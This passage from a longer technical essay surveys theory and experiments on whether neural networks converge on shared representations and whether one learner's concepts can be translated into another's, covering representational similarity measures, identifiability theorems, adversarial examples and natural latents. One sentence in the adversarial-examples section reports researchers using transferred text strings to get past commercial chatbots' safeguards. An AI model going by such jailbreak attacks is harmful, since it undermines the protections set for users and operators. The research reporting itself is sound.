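As with a high CKA, though, high accuracy can hide a missing concept. Suppose model *A* distinguishes diamond from cut glass along a direction that accounts for 1% of the squared length of its embedding for a text about jewellery, and model *B* makes no such distinction. A translation from *B* that gets everything else right would still have a cosine of √0.99, or about 0.995, with *A*'s embedding. It would find the right text unless the candidates included one that differed only in saying glass instead of diamond. To test whether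 a translation captures the distinction, researchers would need to use pairs of texts that differ only in this way.

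## When the data force a shared representation

Experiments can compare only networks that someone has trained. A proof could show that any learner meeting certain conditions, even one with a non-human design, must form the same representation. Step 3 of the argument needs a result like this. Researchers have proved several, but real networks only partly meet the conditions.

### Three pressures

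Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge, and they call each one a hypothesis.

The multitask scaling hypothesis starts from the logical point that a representation good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for any five of them, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of representations that work. The conjecture is that the remaining representations resemble one another, but they don't always. For example, two of the modular-addition networks can get every sum right and still have a CKA of 0.

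According to the capacity hypothesis, bigger networks are more likely to converge on a shared representation. The argument assumes that there is only one best representation and that the networks' training objectives all favour it. Two large networks can then both get close to it, while two small ones may approximate it in different ways.

A larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which on its own would make convergence less likely. Huh and colleagues address this problem with the simplicity bias hypothesis. They cite several studies of deep networks' tendency to find simple fits even when nothing in the objective penalises complexity, and conjecture that this bias grows with network size and leaves fewer solutions. The networks trained to draw a skull are a reason for caution, since gradient descent gave them needlessly complicated internals.

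*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that Huh and colleagues didn't test the claim about tasks experimentally. Park (2026) tested it in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, using small Transformers that answered questions about 5,075 real cities. The models received only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates. The seven kinds of question included the distance between two cities and the angle formed by three.

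Models trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently. For example, distance questions produced thread-like shapes and angle questions a curved sheet. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in three of the four layers Park examined, even when the models had no task in common. The single-task models were also accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Park calls this partial evidence because all the models had the same architecture. The tasks were also unusually closely related, since two coordinates per city are enough to answer every question.

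Park then taught 100 invented cities to a model that had already learned all seven tasks. When the new training data used these cities only in distance questions, the model couldn't use them in the other tasks. Introducing the cities through angle questions worked much better. So even a model with a good map of the world may fail to treat location as a single variable that every task can use, which is what step 2 requires of concepts.

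### From co-occurrence to a common geometry

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. Their four-step proof concerns contrastive learners, which learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random.

1. The world is a series of separate events. *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a pair of nearby events consists of *a* and *b*, and *P*(*a*) is how common *a* is overall.
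2. The best possible judgement of whether a pair occurred together depends on log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]. This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often.
3. The learner bases its judgement on the inner product of its two vectors. With perfect training, *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*, where *c* is a constant.
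4. Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one sound, and no two events produce the same image or the same sound. The images of *a* and *b* then occur together exactly as often as *a* and *b* do, and so do the sounds. A learner that receives only images and one that receives only sounds therefore end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant.

Imagine a world with four equally common events: a diamond, a piece of cut glass, a church bell and a choir. If events were independent, each ordered pair would have a probability of 1/16. Suppose instead that an event follows itself with probability 1/8, that diamond and glass (or bell and choir) occur together with probability 1/16, and that all other pairs have probability 1/32. Using logarithms to base 2, the PMI values are:

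| | Diamond | Glass | Bell | Choir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Glass | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bell | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choir | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

No set of vectors has exactly these inner products. The 16 entries add up to −4, but their sum would have to equal the squared length of the four vectors' sum, which can't be negative. Adding *c* = 1 to every entry solves this. The vectors for diamond and glass are then 60 degrees apart, as are those for bell and choir, and all other pairs are at right angles. Any contrastive learner that reaches the optimum with this constant arranges its vectors this way, possibly rotated, whether it learned from images or sounds.

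The proof fails if observations lose information. Suppose a learner reads captions that call both diamond and glass "jewel". Half of all events are jewels, and 3/8 of all pairs are two jewels, so the PMI of "jewel" with itself is log₂(1.5), or about 0.58. The image learner's PMI is 1 for two diamonds and 0 for a diamond and a piece of glass, while the caption learner's is 0.58 for both. More training on the same captions can't teach the caption learner to distinguish diamond from glass. But the PMI between a jewel and a bell is still −1, so the two learners agree on the coarse structure but not the fine structure.

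The proof also fails when captions contain random errors. If the captions used both words but swapped them a quarter of the time, the two values would be 0.70 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for observations that lose no information and add no randomness.

They illustrated the idea with colour. From the small photographs in CIFAR-10, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart and calculated the PMI of their colours. They then placed the colours in three dimensions so that those with a high PMI lay close together. For language, they put 20 colour words into sentences such as "This color is red" and arranged the colours using the distances between the words' representations in each of two language models. Both methods gave roughly the same layout as a standard colour space based on human perception.

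Colour is a favourable case, because three dimensions are enough to represent it and people describe it with a small set of words. The image layout also came directly from the PMI table rather than from a trained network. One of the language models was trained to predict missing words, so the similarity isn't limited to contrastive learners, but the proof doesn't explain why it extends to that model.

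Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that PMI explains convergence in practice. Different datasets may have different PMI tables. A table for billions of items may be too complicated for vectors of at most a few thousand numbers to reproduce, even with the best constant. Models such as CLIP adjust an extra scaling factor during training, which changes the optimum. It is also unclear what the result implies for language models that predict the next token.

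If the proof did apply, it would establish a much stronger similarity than the experiments have found. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges standards of similarity by strength in a partial order. The platonic hypothesis claims convergence by the standard at the top, but the evidence from shared neighbours only supports one near the bottom.

### What equal predictions guarantee

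A different theorem covers models that predict the next token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that score each possible output *y* by an inner product:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's last-layer representation of the input and *g*(*y*) is its vector for the output. GPT-2, BERT and many image classifiers have this form. Suppose a second model, with *f*′ and *g*′, gives exactly the same probabilities.

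1. Both models must give any two outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂ the same ratio of probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)) · *f*(*x*), so this quantity is the same in both models.
2. If the last layer has *M* dimensions, *M* suitable pairs of outputs give *M* equations, which combine into *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*). The columns of *L* and *L*′ are the differences between output vectors.
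3. If both matrices are invertible, *f*(*x*) = *Af*′(*x*), where *A* is the same for every input.

The two representations are therefore the same apart from an invertible linear map *A*. If the first model represents the amount of diamond as a weighted sum *w* · *f*(*x*), the second represents it as (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *f*′(*x*). But *A* may stretch some directions much more than others, so the models' CKA could still be low.

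The proof requires more possible outputs than dimensions. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its last layer has at most a few thousand dimensions. A classifier's ten categories have only nine independent differences between them, so the theorem can't cover all of a 64-neuron layer. This fits the earlier finding that such layers share only about ten dimensions.

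Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that linear maps matched the models' last layers to each other more closely than they matched three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although the theorem strictly applies only to last layers of equal width, and the widths of these models differ. In image networks trained without labels, the match also improved with more data and larger networks.

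Separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that they do not when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Ordinary training in effect adjusts a model to reduce the KL divergence between the data and the model.

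KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat, one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and "chair" one in a billion, while another model reverses the two. The swap adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. But each word's score differs by 6.9 between the models, so the two models' vectors may have to be arranged quite differently.

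Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that grouped inputs into the same clusters but arranged them in a different order. As they lengthened the output vectors, the KL divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA between their representations never rose above 0.001. So two models can make almost the same predictions even when no linear map comes close to matching their representations.

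Two image classifiers showed a similar reshuffling. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and their mean CCA was 0.55. However, these networks had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, and their predictions were not very close. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so width may help even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

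A stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare two models' scores before they are turned into probabilities, so unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. They prove that if the scores are close enough, a linear map nearly turns one model's representations into the other's. A small KL divergence can ensure this too, provided that no output's probability falls below some minimum. But with 50,000 tokens, the squared difference in scores can be up to about 23 million times the KL divergence, even with the highest possible minimum.

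They also trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". A student trained to reduce the KL divergence between its predictions and the teacher's could match those predictions but lose visual attributes that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representation. Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept more of these attributes.

Cifuentes adds a condition that resembles simplicity. He studies transducers, machines with hidden states that take an action at each step and produce an observation. In general, two transducers can behave the same way but have structures that don't match even approximately. If both are linear and use as few dimensions as possible, similar behaviour implies similar structure, and the difference in structure grows at most in proportion to the difference in behaviour. He proves a similar result for transducers whose next state follows from the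 current state, action and observation. Applying these results to neural networks requires assuming that the networks contain such minimal machines.

### How training can select one solution

Suppose a network has to compute 6*x* by multiplying its input *x* by one weight and then another. It could use the weights 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or any other pair whose product is 6. A deep linear network, where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, likewise has infinitely many solutions, and almost all of them have different internal representations.

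Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show how training could still select one. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using small random samples, so the gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change) varies from sample to sample. This variation has approximately the same effect as adding a small penalty for large gradients. In the example, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and lowest, at 12, when both weights are √6.

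They prove that for deep linear networks, this penalty leaves only solutions in which every layer has the same representation, apart from rotation and scale. The representations also match between two networks of different widths and depths, even if the networks receive the data in different forms, provided that an invertible linear map connects those forms. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), which first presented the theorem, reports this pattern in two linear networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits.

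All the solutions compute the same function, so none of Huh and colleagues' three pressures causes this convergence. Ziyin and Chuang show that the result fails if training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, or if each network receives some information that the other lacks. Transforming the targets also breaks it, so the proof doesn't cover learners that predict different things.

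Bangachev and colleagues object that the proof makes depth irrelevant. If every layer has the same representation, the intermediate layers do little useful work, unlike those in a practical network. Ziyin and Chuang accept that extending the result to nonlinear networks is an important next step.

### Shared attributes, training differences and noise

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation that allows for imperfect agreement. They model a network's representation of an item *X* as

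*f*(*X*) = *A*(*Z* ∘ *M*) + η

*Z* is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the item has, such as being hard or transparent. This list is called the signal, and it is the same for every network. *M* gives the strength of each attribute, *A* gives its direction in activation space, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. *A* and *M* depend on the network's design and training, and their effect is called the bias. The last term, η, is noise from limited data.

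If the attribute directions are nearly at right angles, two items' inner product depends mostly on the attributes they share. Suppose each item has four attributes of strength 0.5. Diamond and sapphire share three, so their inner product is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Diamond and cut glass share two, which gives 0.5. Another network might use somewhat different strengths and get different inner products but still place diamond closer to sapphire than to cut glass.

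Bangachev and colleagues prove that when bias and noise are small, items that share enough attributes are close together in every such network. This would explain why networks agree more about neighbours than about exact distances. But the proof assumes that all the networks use the same attributes, which is much of what the argument about goals needs to establish.

They tested this idea by training sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations of images and their captions, taken from language, vision and image–text models. If shared attributes cause the similarity, the autoencoders' features should agree more closely than the original activations. When agreement was measured by comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 items, the features usually did agree more closely, especially between models of different modalities. Most of the exceptions were pairs of models from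 the same modality.

This supports their account but doesn't confirm it. They removed features that were active on more than 10% of items or on almost no items, which could raise agreement regardless of its cause. Autoencoders trained on the same network can also find different features, so better agreement doesn't show that the features are the world's true attributes. The largest models they tested had only four billion parameters.

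They tested the other two parts of the model, bias and noise, more simply. Subtracting each model's average representation, which should remove some of the bias, increased agreement for every pair. For noise, they compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common and rare English words. Agreement was lower for rarer words and fell roughly in line with 1/√frequency, even among words of the same type or words that formed a single token. If noise follows this rule, a concept that appears a hundredth as often has ten times as much noise. Two learners that rarely encounter diamond might therefore represent it quite differently, even if they agree about common things.

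### Which conditions real learners meet

| Result | What it guarantees | Main conditions | Do real learners meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence (Huh and colleagues) | The same inner products, apart from a constant | A contrastive objective, ideal training and enough dimensions; observations that lose nothing and add no noise | Some models have the right objective, but images and captions both lose information |
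| Equal predictions (Roeder and colleagues) | Last layers related by an invertible linear map | Identical probabilities; the same outputs; equal width; more outputs than dimensions | Language models have enough outputs, but their predictions almost never match exactly |
| Nearly equal scores (Nielsen and colleagues) | Last layers approximately related by a linear map | The same outputs and width; very close scores, even for unlikely outputs | Ordinary training doesn't ensure close scores |
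| Transducers (Cifuentes) | Approximately the same minimal structure | Similar behaviour; a minimal linear or predictive machine | Unknown for most networks |
| Deep linear networks (Ziyin and Chuang) | The same representation in every layer, apart from rotation and scale | Linear layers; equivalent inputs; the same targets; no weight decay | Practical networks are nonlinear, and many use weight decay |
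| Shared attributes (Bangachev and colleagues) | Similar neighbours | The same attributes in every network; little bias or noise | Experiments give indirect support |

A learner with no human data might predict different outputs from a language model, or even different kinds of output. Some theorems derive a common representation instead of assuming shared attributes. Of these, only the co-occurrence proof covers two learners with different senses and no outputs in common, and it does so by assuming that their senses lose no information about the world.

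## Shared world, shared data or shared design?

Step 3 of the argument is about any capable learner, including one with a non-human design and no human data. Almost none of the networks tested so far are like that, so some of their similarity may come from shared data or design rather than from the world.

### Untrained networks

One way to isolate the effect of design is to compare networks before training, when their weights are random. Any similarity must then come from the design and the inputs.

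*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families in this way, using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit found a similar reversal for one pair of models, but only on some measures.

| Models | Measure (higher means more alike) | Untrained | Trained |
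|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models | Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| 14 language models | Shared nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | Linear CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | Procrustes similarity | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | Shared nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes models less similar as each develops its own circuits.

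The CKA scores are weak evidence for this, because wide layers score highly by chance when there are few inputs. With 800 questions and the 3,000–4,000 neurons per layer typical of models this size, unrelated random activations would score about 0.8. A score of 0.864 may therefore reflect little real agreement. Training can also lower CKA without removing any agreement. Cárdenas Piepereit points out that trained language models have a few enormous activations, which can dominate both CKA and the Procrustes measure.

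The nearest-neighbour result is harder to dismiss, since chance would give only about 0.01. Questions that were close together in one untrained model tended to be close together in the other. This is probably because random weights preserve much of the input, so two questions that share many words produce similar activations in any untrained Transformer. The overlap would then reflect the questions' wording rather than learned concepts.

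Even if two untrained networks really are similar, their similarity score doesn't show how much of the similarity between trained networks comes from their design. The two networks could start out similar because both preserve the wording of their input, lose that similarity during training, and become similar again because both learned some chemistry.

Other comparisons suggest that much of the similarity comes from learning. In Cárdenas Piepereit's pair, the trained models shared three to six times as many neighbours as the untrained ones. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained image encoders were 30–100 times as similar as their untrained counterparts. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares the directions from one item to another, reports almost no similarity between untrained networks. Design alone therefore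 can't explain the similarity in general, though how much it contributes in language models remains uncertain.

### Agreement without shared reasoning

Usama and Chang also tested whether models that represent a question similarly then reason about it similarly. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on questions that few of them answered correctly (0.897) than on questions that most of them answered correctly (0.830). This difference was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

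Chance inflation doesn't easily explain these differences, because the two groups of questions were about the same size and came from the same models. But the results depend heavily on which layers are compared. Elsewhere, the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 after the dividing point.

In another test, a classifier trained to detect correct answers in one model was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that the classifier used, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test. This shows that two models can share information without either depending on it for its answers. The models may still use that information, since other directions might make up for the removed ones.

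### Changing the data but not the design

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect of data by training image classifiers and small language models of the same design on different examples. CKA generally rose as two networks shared more of their training examples.

They also varied the task, using pictures that each contained a digit and a coloured shape. They trained pairs of networks on the same pictures but varied how much their labels overlapped. One network might name the shape and the other the digit, or both might name everything. CKA rose as the labels overlapped more. So sharing examples and sharing a task both matter, at least in small networks. But even when two networks had no examples in common, their examples came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen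 if the data came from different sources.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated a table *S* of similarities between images and approximated it as

*S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ

where *W* has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every image a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals, and another to red things. The researchers paired up the dimensions of every two models and scored each dimension by how closely it matched its partners, with a correction for chance. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeated runs on a single model would typically give 0.84. Untrained networks scored near the bottom.

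This method comes closer to testing step 2 than a similarity score for a whole layer does, because it is designed to find separate variables. The most widely shared dimensions were also the easiest to interpret. People could find no meaning in 4% of them, compared with 78% of the least shared dimensions. Most of the shared dimensions reflected kinds of object. But the unshared dimensions contributed just as much as the shared ones to each model's pattern of similarities, so the models also differed a great deal.

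Mahner and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Among 64 models trained on the same photographs, architecture had no significant effect on how widely shared a model's dimensions were. It also didn't matter whether models learned from the standard ImageNet collection or a much larger version. Seven CLIP models with the same design but different web datasets had unusually similar scores. More extreme changes did matter. A model trained only on faces had fewer shared dimensions than models trained on varied objects, and models trained on tasks such as removing noise from images had fewer than models trained to recognise objects.

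Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single choice of architecture, objective or data accounts for the shared dimensions. However, some of their groups were too small to rule out moderate effects, and nearly all the models learned from photographs that people chose to take. A comparison with macaques, which don't learn from the internet, partly addresses the concern about photographs. Models with more shared dimensions better predicted activity in the macaque visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.74. But macaques are primates with eyes like ours, and the test images showed everyday human objects.

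### Learners that depend less on human description

Scientific models offer a better test, because atoms don't come with human captions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive the positions of atoms in space, and others receive a string of characters that encodes which atoms are bonded. On small molecules, the representations of these two kinds of model were more similar than those of vision and language models in Huh and colleagues' experiment. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model.

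The agreement was much less impressive on unfamiliar materials. On materials like those in their training data, models resembled each other mainly if they had learned from the same dataset, even if their designs differed. When the researchers gave materials models large molecules of an unfamiliar kind, nearly all the models predicted poorly, yet their representations were very similar. They had all lost the same important information, so high similarity can reflect a shared failure. On these molecules, models with the same design resembled each other most. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well without resembling the other good models.

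This is evidence of convergence within a domain, on data that mostly come from physical simulations. It is still encouraging for the argument, because distinguishing diamond from graphite should help a model predict the energy of carbon structures. But Edamadaka and colleagues compared whole representations and didn't look for a variable that makes this distinction.

World models are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained several of them in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope-moving task. Each had a frozen vision network, which turned images into vectors, and a predictor, which learned to forecast the next vectors. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks differed.

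At the start of training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that fed them. They generally became more alike as they learned, without returning to the arrangement in the vision networks. This suggests that learning to predict the same environment itself makes predictors more alike. The predictor attached to ResNet, the only vision network that wasn't a Transformer, stayed different from the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet version was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so it may have learned too little to converge. Every predictor had the same design, objective and environment, so the experiment supports convergence only under those conditions.

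AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that many human chess concepts, such as the balance of material, could still be read from its activations. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but human players don't. They searched for directions in its activations that separated its chosen line of play from a worse one. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four then did better on new puzzles.

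AlphaZero thus shares some concepts with people and has others that people lacked but could apparently learn. This fits the version of convergence in which different learners each acquire part of a common stock of concepts. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only four players. The common stock may also be specific to chess, since AlphaZero and the grandmasters had to master the same human-made rules.

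### Shared features that people don't use

Networks can also share features with one another that they don't share with people. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network give the wrong answer. For instance, slight noise can make an image classifier label a dog as a cat. The same noise often makes other networks misclassify the image too, even if they have different designs.

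In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed as an explanation that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the right label. To test this, they altered photographs so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen category, then relabelled each photograph with that category. People would see dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. Yet a new network trained on this dataset classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% by guessing. It could have learned this only from patterns that the altered photographs shared with ordinary ones.

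Not every adversarial example works this way. In a reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that didn't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Later results on transfer have been mixed. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used strings of text developed on other models to get past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to transfer image attacks between models that take both images and text.

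Shared features of this kind weaken step 3. A faint pattern that predicts "cat" in one collection of photographs may depend on the cameras or on how people selected the pictures, and a learner with different senses would have no reason to find it. These features don't directly threaten step 4, which doesn't require a goal to use human concepts.

### Convergence as in evolution

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, suggests an explanation for this mixed evidence. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they all had to move fast through water, although their ancestors looked very different. The shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no backbone, look nothing like sharks. According to the essay, learners likewise arrive at the same concepts when they have similar data, face similar pressures,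 try to do similar things and have a limited range of solutions. This convergence can disappear if those conditions change.

Some of the conditions are very general. Computation takes resources, so every learner benefits from describing its data briefly. Treating an apple as a single object, for example, saves describing each of its roughly 10²⁵ atoms. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would have the concepts of arithmetic, geometry and objects. Aliens that live at a similar scale to people would probably also have the concepts of containers and tools, but they would need to study humans to learn the concepts of chairs and money. On this view, diamond is a fairly safe example of a shared concept, at least for learners that have to deal with solid materials.

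The essay uses adversarial examples to show how a concept can depend on design. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about natural photographs, but changes that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, which required consistent answers across scales. Attacks on these classifiers had to make changes that people could recognise. For example, an attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. The more human-like concepts appeared only when the design included this constraint.

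A defender of natural abstractions can reply that the analogy supports their side, because sharks and dolphins are alike due to how water flows, which is a fact about the world. One reader, commenting on the essay, also argues that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. But the reader concedes that if convergence required many more shared pressures, the natural abstraction hypothesis would no longer be strong enough to be interesting.

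The disagreement is therefore largely about how many conditions learners must share, which experiments can test. So far, the results support the essay's more cautious view. The materials models still depended heavily on their datasets, and training to classify photographs wasn't enough to produce robust human-like concepts. But those models were trained on narrow tasks, and a system that had to predict everything about a scene might learn consistency across scales without a designer building it in.

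### Do shared relations show what is represented?

Several philosophers and researchers accept that networks are similar but deny that this shows networks are converging on reality. *Reality and Practice* points out that similarity scores compare only relations among items, and that Huh and colleagues' proof leads to a table of how often things occur together. The mathematics doesn't require an ideal reality behind those relations. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper suggests instead that categories are useful groupings that human practice holds together. On this reading, the shared geometry reflects that practice at one time and will change as the practice does.

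The best realist reply is that relations can be facts about the world too. How often lightning comes before thunder doesn't depend on how people talk. If two learners capture such relations, they have learned something about the world, even if they know nothing about its ultimate nature. The reading based on practice also fits evidence from captions and photographs better than evidence from crystal energies, because human practice has little influence on the energy of a crystal.

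In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) trace the shared structure to human experience. Things people encounter together appear together in what they write, draw and record, so text and images end up with similar patterns. Even recordings that seem objective are made to suit people. Ordinary photographs capture only visible light, usually from about eye level, and audio recordings keep the frequencies people can hear. Ramidi and Scharp also note that "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese models, an agreement that can't come from dragons themselves because they don't exist.

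A realist can accept the point about dragons, because stories about them are part of the world that produces text. Ramidi and Scharp's explanation also begins with patterns among real things, which cause the patterns in human experience. Their main target is the claim that shared representations reveal the fundamental structure of reality, and the argument about goals doesn't need that claim, because diamond can be a useful concept without being fundamental. (A separate argument from physics, that no concept is independent of the observer, would be a more direct threat.)

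Their objection about human data is harder to answer with existing networks. They propose building simulated worlds whose true variables are known, generating images, sounds and text from them, and checking whether separately trained models recover those variables. They also suggest comparing models with the brains of other species.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between networks can't show what their internal states are about. They use a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state becomes active when a dog is present, and sometimes also when a horse is present in poor light. It could represent dogs and occasionally be wrong, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. The same ambiguity would apply to a second network with exactly the same pattern of activity, so even a perfect similarity score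 couldn't resolve it.

One common solution is that a state's content depends on its function, or what the system uses it for. Some versions of this view tie function to biological evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which learning from success and failure can also give a state a function. The realist can then reply that if training has shaped a state because it helps a network predict which stones scratch glass, and later layers use it for that purpose, there are grounds for saying that it represents hardness. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the predictions change in the right way.

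The reply works only where training has distinguished the alternatives. If training never required a network to tell diamond from a good imitation, the network could have a state whose function fits "diamond" and "diamond or good imitation" equally well. Another network with the same gap in its training could have a state that matches perfectly.

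## When one learner's concepts can be translated into another's

Two learners can make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In their theory of natural abstractions, they try to avoid it by looking for variables that any learner making the same predictions has enough information to work out, whatever its design.

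### Information that stays relevant far away

The theory began with an idea that Wentworth set out in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020). A good high-level description keeps the information that matters far away and discards the rest. For example, an astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat another star as a single point, because at that distance only the star's total mass and the position of its centre of mass make a difference. If *X* is one part of the world, a summary *f*(*X*) has to satisfy

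*P*(distant things | *X*) = *P*(distant things | *f*(*X*))

"Distant" can mean far away in space, in time or along a chain of causes. Planning needs a stronger condition, because the summary must also predict what happens if someone changes *X*. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the second half of the trip knowing only which highway they will take and roughly when they will reach it, no matter how they get there.

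A gas in equilibrium behaves much like Wentworth's box of bouncing balls. If an observer divides the gas into chunks that each contain a vast number of molecules, knowing the exact position of a molecule in one chunk doesn't help predict a distant chunk, but knowing the temperature does, because both chunks share it.

An observer can also measure the temperature in any chunk. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes the same property in a gear. An observer can work out how fast the gear is turning from many different patches of metal, then use the speed to predict how the other patches move. Wentworth sketches an argument there that keeping this highly redundant information is equivalent to keeping the information that matters at a distance.

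None of this proves that the summaries are short, but Wentworth argues that science could hardly work as it does unless they often were.

### Two conditions on a hidden variable

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two ideal Bayesian reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign probabilities to two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two chunks of the gas. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, but each explains the connection between the parts with a different hidden variable, or latent. A natural latent Λ meets two conditions.

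- Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). Once an observer knows the temperature, examining one chunk reveals nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. An observer can work out the temperature from either chunk without the other.

Bob's latent has to satisfy only mediation, which means that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common.

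Some systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and the parts are independent once that value is known. Real systems nearly always meet these conditions only approximately.

In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, which required only that dropping any one of many parts lose no information about the latent. They conjectured that whenever a latent meets this weaker condition, there is also one that meets the stricter condition with a comparable error, and they offered a bounty for a proof. They published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, found that one step was invalid, and announced a new proof a year later.

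### Why the translation exists

The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. The exact case has a short proof.

1. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂).
2. Fix a value of Bob's latent. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too.
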